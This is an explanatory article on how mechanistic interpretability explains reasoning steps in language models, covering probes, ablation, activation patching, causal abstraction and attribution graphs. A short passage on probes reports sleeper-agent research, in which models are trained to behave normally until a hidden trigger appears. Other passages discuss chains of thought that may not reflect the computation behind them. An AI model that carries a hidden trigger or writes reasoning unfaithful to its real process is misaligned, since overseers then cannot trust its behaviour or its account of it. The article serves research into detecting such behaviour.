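# Explaining components and explaining steps: what mechanistic interpretability shows about reasoning in language models

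## How a language model produces a chain of reasoning

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network cause what it does. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now also train these models to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study that text as well as the network's internals. People want to know why one line follows another, and whether the lines are the reasoning that produced the answer.

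A user asks a model to solve an equation, and the model writes "2x + 3 = 13, so 2x = 10, so x = 5". Even in this simple case, explaining where the 5 came from requires some knowledge of how a model produces any symbol.

### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given text that ends with "so x =", for example, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One such run of the network is called a forward pass.

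Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. GPT-3, for instance, has 96. Many interpretability researchers describe the stack in terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token enters as an embedding, a long list of numbers. That list starts off a residual stream, a running total kept separately for each position in the text, to which every layer adds its own output. The stream does no processing itself. It is the channel through which layers pass results to one another, and at the top of the stack it comes to a plain sum:

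final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

At the last position, the network turns this vector into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can therefore divide the score for "5" into the contributions of individual parts of the network, if they ignore some rescaling between layers.

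Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, gives them weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mix of their information to the current position's stream. At the last "=" in the example, a head might put most of its weight on "10" and bring forward information about that number. A head cannot use later tokens because they do not exist yet.

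MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each layer projects the stream onto a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times the number of dimensions in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. A model solving "2x = 10" would plausibly use attention to gather the 2 and the 10, and MLP layers to calculate 5 from them.

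### From one token to thousands

The forward pass ends in probabilities. A separate procedure, sampling, then draws one token at random in accordance with them, usually after two adjustments. The temperature T rescales the scores z before they become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 have about 0.91 and 0.09 at T = 0.6. Top-p sampling also discards the least likely tokens, keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.95. Because each token is drawn at random from those that remain, the same model can answer the same question with different reasoning steps, and sometimes with different answers.

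The software appends the drawn token to the text and runs the network again on the result. All text generation consists of repeating this loop, and a reasoning trace takes very many repetitions. For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty traces from a 48-layer model working on ten hard mathematics questions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained the model on the output of its larger R1 model. The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. An average trace therefore took about 4,200 forward passes, one per token, and about 200,000 layers of processing in sequence.

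Text is the main link between these passes, but attention heads in later passes also use the activations (the internal numbers) that the network computed at earlier positions. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which models computed information at one token that became useful only several tokens later. So a model can prepare part of a later line while it is still writing an earlier one, and the text may not show this.

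However, these hidden links carry information only from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 30 takes in what layers 29 and below produced at earlier positions. If a result first appears in layer 40, only layers above 40 can use it at later positions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from higher layers back to lower ones only through the written tokens. Once the model has written "10", the number is available to the first layer in every later pass.

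### Chains of thought and reasoning models

Researchers had models write intermediate steps before reasoning models existed. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named the practice and defined a chain of thought as a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps leading to the final answer. These steps come before the answer, whereas explanations typically come after it, and this difference influenced the choice of name. The method was to put worked examples in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%, and other researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone also helped on many problems.

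A reasoning model writes an extended chain of thought without being asked, because developers train it, largely by reinforcement learning, to do so before it answers or acts. This training typically rewards only the final answer, so it reinforces ways of writing the chain that tend to lead to rewarded answers. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain in such training to the network's activations, which are also not supervised directly. By contrast, when a model writes a chain only because a prompt asked for it, training has shaped that text, like any other output, to look helpful.

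Theoretical results suggest that the text of a chain carries part of the computation. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and some problems need more consecutive operations than those layers allow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds a good deal on sequential problems.

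These theorems show what a transformer could compute with the help of text, but not what a trained model does with a particular line. Experiments on whether writing out steps helps have had mixed results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tested the open model OLMo 2 on arithmetic formulas drawn from GSM8K. It got 33.3% right when it answered immediately and 89.8% when it wrote out steps. On capitalising book titles, writing out steps cut its accuracy from 87.5% to 26.7%. Even where the chain helps, its content may not be the reason. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, discuss an experiment in which models solved complex problems while writing rows of dots in place of reasoning. The dots carry no information about the problem, but each one gives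 the model another forward pass.

The equation in the example is so short that a large model may well not need the middle line. The theorems give no reason to assume that "2x = 10" helped the model reach the answer.

### Components, steps and two kinds of explanation

Researchers can break such a system down into parts in two ways. A component is an internal part of the model that they can measure and alter: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Interpretability researchers often prefer features to neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron frequently responds to several unrelated concepts. A component-level explanation describes which components produce an output and how they interact. For the 5, it might name the heads that brought "10"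 forward and the MLP layers that raised the score of "5".

A step is a unit of the written reasoning, usually one sentence, that states a plan, a fact, a calculation, a doubt or a conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues argue for using sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. They sort sentences into eight types, including plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking ("Wait..."). In the running example, each of the three equations counts as a step, although they are all in one sentence.

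A step-level explanation explains why the model wrote one step rather than another, given the steps before it. The alternatives are well defined because the model samples its text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) treat the text up to a given sentence as fixing a probability distribution over everything that could come next, and the continuation in the trace as one sample from that distribution.

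Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for tracing components explain one specific token, and that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. This gives some reason to doubt that component-level explanations, one for each token, would add up to a step-level explanation.

### Three ways to arrive at 5

The model may have computed the 5 from the line before. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found this pattern in small problems like the example, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the activations. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the best probe recovered A only 17.9% of the time before the chain began, but nearly always once it was under way. They then replaced activations with ones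 from a run on a different problem. This affected the value the model wrote next when they did it at the line "B = 2 + 3" in the chain, but had almost no effect at the same equation in the problem statement. However, they built their problems from random digits and variable names, and they caution that tasks too easy to need a chain may behave differently. The result may therefore not hold for "2x + 3 = 13", since school textbooks often repeat equations of this kind.

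Alternatively, the model may have recalled the answer to a familiar problem, in which case it wrote "2x = 10" because solutions usually have such a line. Li and colleagues looked for traces of recall in OLMo 2, whose training text can be searched. For a given token, they took the model's twenty most likely candidates and checked whether their probabilities correlated with how often each candidate followed the same preceding words in the training text. In one case, the model was given a list in which the fruit "pitanga" occurs six times. It went through the list item by item and then wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The correlation for the token "5" was 0.81, and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text. Such a correlation cannot prove recall, since a token may be both frequent and correctly calculated, but it does show that the number at the end of an apparently careful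 count need not come from the counting.

The model may also have done both. A transformer can do this because its residual stream is a sum. One set of components can raise the score of "5" by halving 10 while another raises it by recognising the equation. Pan and colleagues describe similar findings by Dutta and others in Llama-2, where a direct attempt at the question ran alongside the step-by-step procedure until the two converged in later layers.

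The text "2x + 3 = 13, so 2x = 10, so x = 5" is the same whether it came from calculation, recall, or a mixture of the two, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone which process the model used.

### What "why does this step follow?" asks

Part of the trouble is that the question has three meanings, and an answer to one can pass for an answer to another.

One question about a reasoning step is whether it is logically warranted. "x = 5" follows from "2x = 10" because halving both sides of an equation preserves it, and this would hold even if the model had produced the line at random. A warranted step can still be false. In a word problem from Li and colleagues about a hunter, the model misread "three times as many wolves as cougars" and wrote down 9 wolves instead of 36. It then correctly added 9 and 12 to get 21, and 25 and 21 to get 46. Both sums follow from the lines before them, but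 the right total is 73.

The question may instead be about what caused the model to write the step. A full answer includes the prompt, the trained weights, all the earlier text and the random sampling, and it may include influences that don't appear in the trace. These causes can produce warranted steps as well as unwarranted ones.

The question may instead be whether the model wrote the step because of what the earlier step states. This is narrower than asking about causes in general, since an earlier step can have effects that don't depend on its content. It gives the model extra forward passes, as the rows of dots do. It also sets a pattern. After "so 2x = 10, so", an equation for x is expected, whatever number is on the right-hand side. Reasoning faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. It depends on both causes and content, and a chain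 can be unfaithful even if every line is valid.

Suppose the middle line had read "2x = 12". A model that computes its answer from the preceding line would then write "x = 6". A model that had recalled the answer to the original equation would still write "x = 5". If both processes were at work, the answer would depend on which contributed more to the final scores.

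## What it takes to show that a component does something

If a researcher changes the middle line to "2x = 12" and the answer changes to 6, the model's answer depends on that line. But researchers have to examine the activations, and usually alter them, to find where in the network the number enters the calculation and which parts turn it into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking a network down into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Some tests show only that the activations contain a piece of information, while stronger ones show that the output depends on it.

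### Probes: is the information there?

Kudo and colleagues used probes to find out when a model had the value of A. A linear probe has the form

prediction = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one place in the network, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a choice among the possible values. For the running example, a researcher could take the residual stream at the last "=" in thousands of short equations and train a probe to predict the number in the preceding line. If the probe does well on new equations, that number can be recovered from the stream at that point.

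The model may not use the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. And a powerful probe may compute the property itself. If the residual stream contains both 2 and 10, a probe with enough layers could learn to divide 10 by 2 and output 5, even if the model never did the division.

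One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it gets 95% right on the real labels and 90% on random ones, it is good at memorising labels, so the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents the information. Researchers call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a simple probe misses.

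For some purposes, such as monitoring, it can be enough to know that information is present, without knowing how the model produces its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the hidden behaviour from those that did not, although the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Its AUROC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was above 99%.

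### Ablation: does the model need it?

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the output changes. They replace the component's activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with their values on another input. The choice of replacement can affect the result. If an attention head never outputs all zeros in ordinary use, zeroing it gives later layers an unfamiliar input, and the output may get worse for that reason alone.

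Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance that the ablation destroys:

necessity = 1 − (score after ablation / original score)

If ablating a component lowers a model's score on an arithmetic task from 4 to 0.4, the component's necessity score is 0.9. They recommend comparing this with the effect of ablating random components of the same size, because damage to any part of a network may do some harm. They also recommend testing other tasks, because a head whose removal ruins both arithmetic and grammar is necessary for arithmetic, but calling it an arithmetic head would be misleading.

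Researchers can also ablate a single piece of information. In amnesic probing, they train a linear probe, find the direction w in the activations that it relies on, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h′. If performance drops sharply, the model was probably using what the probe found, unless the subtraction also removed something else. If performance stays about the same, the result is inconclusive, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the network.

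### Activation patching: does it carry the difference?

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. In an example with invented figures, the clean run has the text "2x + 3 = 13, so 2x = 10, so x =", and the altered run has "2x = 12" in place of "2x = 10". The score is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6". It is 4 in the clean run, which makes 5 about 55 times as likely as 6 at a temperature of 1. In the altered run it is −2, which makes 6 about seven times as likely as 5.

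The researcher stores the activations from the clean run, then runs the altered text again. This time, at the final "=", she replaces the output of one attention head with the output that the same head had in the clean run. Every later layer works from the replaced value. Suppose the score is now 2.5. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the runs:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

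The model again gives 5 the higher probability, by about 12 to 1, although the text still reads "2x = 12". This is causal evidence because the patched run differs from the altered one only in the head's output. At this position and on this pair of texts, the head's output differs between 10 and 12 in a way that is enough to reverse which answer is more likely.

Recovery scores for different components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't show that the head contributes three quarters of the effect. If a head in a later layer gets its information from this one, patching either might give 0.75.

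The score also doesn't show that the model needs the head. To test that, the researcher would patch in the other direction, putting the head's altered output into the clean run. The score might fall only from 4 to 3.5, because other components also bring forward the 10.

The method also cannot detect anything that is the same in both runs. The model needs the 2 in "2x" to halve 10, so some component presumably brings that 2 forward. But because the 2 is the same in both texts, a head that does nothing else would have a recovery of zero, however much the answer depends on that head. To find it, the researcher would need a different altered run, such as one that reads "5x = 10".

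It is also unclear what the head's output represents. The output may carry the number 10, which later layers halve, or it may already favour the answer 5. Patching it into another run, one that reads "5x = 20, so x =", could help to decide. The patched model should divide 10 by 5 and answer 2 if the output carries 10, but should shift towards 5 if the output carries the answer. The head may also do more than one job. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so a head may not be a natural unit to describe.

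Finally, the recovery formula becomes unreliable when the two runs have similar scores, as Barez and colleagues warn. Suppose the model recalled the answer to the original equation and mostly ignored the middle line. Its score might be 4 in the clean run and 3.8 in the altered run. If a patch raised the altered run's score to 4.4, recovery would be 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which looks like a huge effect. The informative result is that changing the line made almost no difference, so it helps to publish the raw scores along with the ratio.

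### Circuits and how researchers judge them

A circuit claim is about how several components work together. For example, the claim might be that the model produces the 5 by having one head bring forward the 10, another bring forward the 2, and an MLP layer combine them. Testing this requires intervening on the connections between components as well as on the components themselves. In path patching, the researcher changes only what one component passes to another and leaves the first component's other effects unchanged.

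A language model has too many connections to choose among by hand. Barez and colleagues describe an automated method, ACDC, which works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and discards those whose effect is below a threshold. This takes a separate forward pass for each connection tested. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates can be wrong where components interact nonlinearly. Attribution graphs, another approach, consist mainly of features instead of heads and whole layers.

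One standard for judging the resulting circuit is circuit faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. The usual test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered run and measures how much of the original score remains. If 3.2 of an original 4 remains, the circuit's sufficiency score is 0.8. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often also require that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour before they call it faithful. In both senses, the term describes the researchers' account of the network, so a circuit can be entirely faithful even when the model's written reasoning is not.

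A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if nothing in it could be dropped without loss. The whole network is trivially faithful and complete, but not minimal. A circuit can also be minimal but incomplete, which is easier to miss. If either of two heads can supply the 10 by itself, a circuit that includes only one of them may reproduce the model's answers perfectly and still be incomplete. A researcher can detect the omission by removing that head from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, while the model still works because it has the other head.

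Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They cite no study for that range, so it is best treated as an informed impression. They also warn that researchers can identify a real causal pathway, such as an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris, and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

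### Does the network carry out this algorithm?

Labels such as "brings forward the 10" and "combines them" describe an algorithm, and causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries it out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. For a language model that solves "2x + 3 = 13" without writing an intermediate step, a candidate algorithm has the variables c (the number on the right), r = c − 3, and x = r / 2.

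The network is a causal model as well, with activations for variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a mapping, τ, that translates activations into values of c, r and x in such a way that interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i))

Here ω translates each change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Most experiments use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on a different input. For example, r is 10 on "2x + 3 = 13" and 12 on "2x + 3 = 15". If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first equation but sets r to 12, it returns 6. She then runs the network on the first equation, replaces the activations that supposedly hold r with those from the second, and checks whether the network also answers 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of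 such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues note that interchange interventions on neural networks are often called activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a definite prediction for every patch. The earlier test with "5x = 20" worked this way, since the two accounts of the head predicted different answers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the search for a mapping with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the task is to decide whether this relation is the same for both pairs. An obvious algorithm classifies each pair and then compares the results. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task and looked for groups of neurons that represented "these two are the same". They found none, but when they rotated the space of activations, so that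 each new axis was a weighted mixture of neurons, they found the algorithm's intermediate results, and swapping them had the predicted effects.

The framework also clarifies what it takes for an activation to represent something. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements. The activation must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only whether the information is present, while an intervention can also test whether the system uses it. The activations for r would misrepresent it if they held 12 when the correct value from the equation was 10, and the model answered 6 as a result.

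### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look useless. Sometimes the network already has two routes to the answer, as with the two heads that can each supply the 10. In other cases, removing a component changes how a later one behaves, and the later one makes up for some of the loss. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

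Suppose a model's score falls from 4 to 3.8 when a researcher removes head A, to 3.9 when she removes head B, and to 0.5 when she removes both. Each of the first two results alone suggests that the removed head is dispensable. All three together show that the model depends on having at least one of the two heads.

To account for compensation, researchers can remove components in groups as well as singly. Testing every group soon takes too much computation, since twenty candidate heads form more than a million possible groups. Researchers can also measure what a head adds directly to the score of "5" in an intact run. This avoids compensation but misses whatever the head contributes through later layers. In practice, a large drop after an ablation is fairly good evidence that a component matters if random ablations do much less harm, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

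### When several circuits fit

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to search very widely for alternatives. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they found 535.8 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations.

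They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement each one. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. The tests therefore could not establish which algorithm the network used or where it was.

The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys and that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they argue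 that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

One reply is that explanations need not be unique as long as they are useful. If two circuits both predict what the model will do and allow people to control it, it may not matter which is correct. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable when the aim is to change a model's behaviour, but much less satisfactory when the question is whether the model calculated the 5 or recalled it. If one circuit shows the model halving 10 and an equally good one shows it recognising the equation, the question is still open.

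The alternative is to set stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't help much in these experiments, because it still left more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for leaving out any component. Testing new inputs can also help. A model could not recall the answer to an unfamiliar equation such as "2x + 3 = 7391", so solving it would be evidence of calculation. But the model might still recall the answer to the familiar equation.

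### When any mapping is allowed

The rotation that Geiger and others used is a fairly simple linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be linear or simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under conditions they consider reasonable. This makes the test uninformative. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. Another is that every layer has some possible activations that would lead to each output.

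If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complex mapping can compute from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. It can then select activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so computation done by the mapping is wrongly attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". With a flexible non-linear mapping, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task at all.

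The natural reply is to allow only linear mappings, and the same experiments give this some support. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training started. A linear mapping followed the model's performance much more closely and matched the algorithm almost perfectly only when training was complete. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a learned mapping had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. A mapping that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones.

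Sutter and colleagues still don't regard linearity as a principled solution. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of it. Some evidence also suggests that some networks store information in non-linear forms, which a linear mapping would miss. But Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable in a non-linear form. For now, high interchange accuracy is weak evidence unless researchers also report what kinds of mapping they allowed and how the same method scored on an untrained network and on inputs unlike those used to fit the mapping.

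### A common standard for evidence

Studies in this field often report different measurements, which makes them hard to compare. Barez and colleagues also criticize the use of examples chosen to make a method look good and the lack of comparisons with simple alternatives. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of intervening? | Correlation between a component's score and the effect of patching it |
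| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance after removing them, and with only them active |
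| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better? | How much the explanation improves their predictions of its behaviour |

"Attribution faithfulness" is narrower than circuit faithfulness. It is the accuracy of a method's estimates, such as edge attribution patching's estimates of effects that path patching could measure directly. The recovery score of 0.75 also falls under this heading, and it doesn't measure the other four. The researcher would still have to test, for example, whether the head has the same effect when the equation reads "13 = 2x + 3", and whether patching it disturbs the model's answers to unrelated questions.

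Barez and colleagues ask researchers to fix the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success in advance, to include baselines such as random directions and individual neurons, and to publish results on all five dimensions along with the failures. Stability is the dimension most likely to expose the problem Méloux and colleagues found. If a network contains many equally good circuits, a search that starts from a different random seed may well return a different one. However, agreement between seeds would not prove that a circuit is the only one, because the search method could be biased towards one kind of circuit.

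A good result on causal validity does not guarantee control either. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can locate a mechanism and confirm it by intervention but still fail to change the behaviour reliably, partly because the model compensates. They concede that other measures could also be reasonable, that their thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies. They also caution that results can depend on the task, so a method that explains factual recall well may explain reasoning badly.

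## Tracing how one token is computed

Activation patching usually starts with a guess about which component matters. Circuit tracing instead starts with a prompt and the token the model produced, and works backwards to build an attribution graph of the features that contributed to that token. Most later work builds on the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and set out in *Circuit Tracing*. The graph describes a more readable substitute for the model, so researchers have to check what they find in it against the original model.

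### Replacing neurons with features

MLP layers are the hardest part of a transformer to interpret. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A circuit traced through neurons therefore tends to become too large to study.

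An alternative is to use a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to take the same input as an MLP layer and give roughly the same output. It has many more units than the MLP layer, but only a few are active at a time, and each one often responds to a single recognisable concept. The units serve as the features in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

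feature activations: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

reconstructed MLP output: ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), for all layers k up to ℓ

Here x is the residual stream, and the two sets of weights W determine what each feature responds to and what it adds. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the gap between ŷ and the real MLP output and penalizes having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

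Features that span layers produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, one activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that merging features this way gives the replacement model a different causal structure from the model it is meant to explain.

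### Matching the original on one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as an error node. Error nodes contribute to later features but have no inputs and no interpretation, so when one makes an important contribution, the researchers can't trace that contribution any further back.

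They also record the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and the scaling factors that the network applies between layers, and hold both fixed. Attention patterns depend nonlinearly on the activations. If a feature could change both what information a head moves and which position it comes from, a single number could not describe the feature's effect on a later feature. With the patterns and scaling factors fixed, heads move information between positions in constant proportions, and doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution to the next feature's input. The drawback is that the graph can show what information a head moved but not why it moved that information rather than something else.

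After these corrections, the local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is built to match, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

### From edge weights to a readable graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

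A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its effective linear weight on the target. To find w, the researchers follow what the source adds to the residual stream, including what the fixed attention heads carry to other positions, and calculate how strongly the target responds to it. The edge covers only direct effects. If one feature affects another through a third, the graph has two edges.

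Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and its effective weight on a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the token "Austin", is 0.5 (these figures are invented). The edge weight is their product, 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. As long as this is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 3, so the edges account for it completely.

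Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. In the example, Texas supplies 2 of the total input of 4 to "say Austin", or 0.5. If "say Austin" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output token, that path gives Texas an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Its other paths add to this. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

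Researchers label each feature by hand, looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then group features with similar roles into supernodes. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one unit because the prompt required an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of cases they needed.

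### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two hops, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

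The graph contained both hops. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, and both this group and the Texas features promoted "say Austin". But the Dallas features also had positive connections straight to "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. Haiku therefore seems to have worked out the answer and recalled it at the same time, which is one of the possibilities for the 5 in "2x + 3 = 13".

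To test the graph, the researchers inhibited groups of features in Haiku itself by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but not Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

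In a further test, the researchers replaced the middle hop. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger injection.

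The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use these features to get from a state to its capital. It doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributed to "Austin" in the unaltered run, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough signal could override a shortcut that normally matters.

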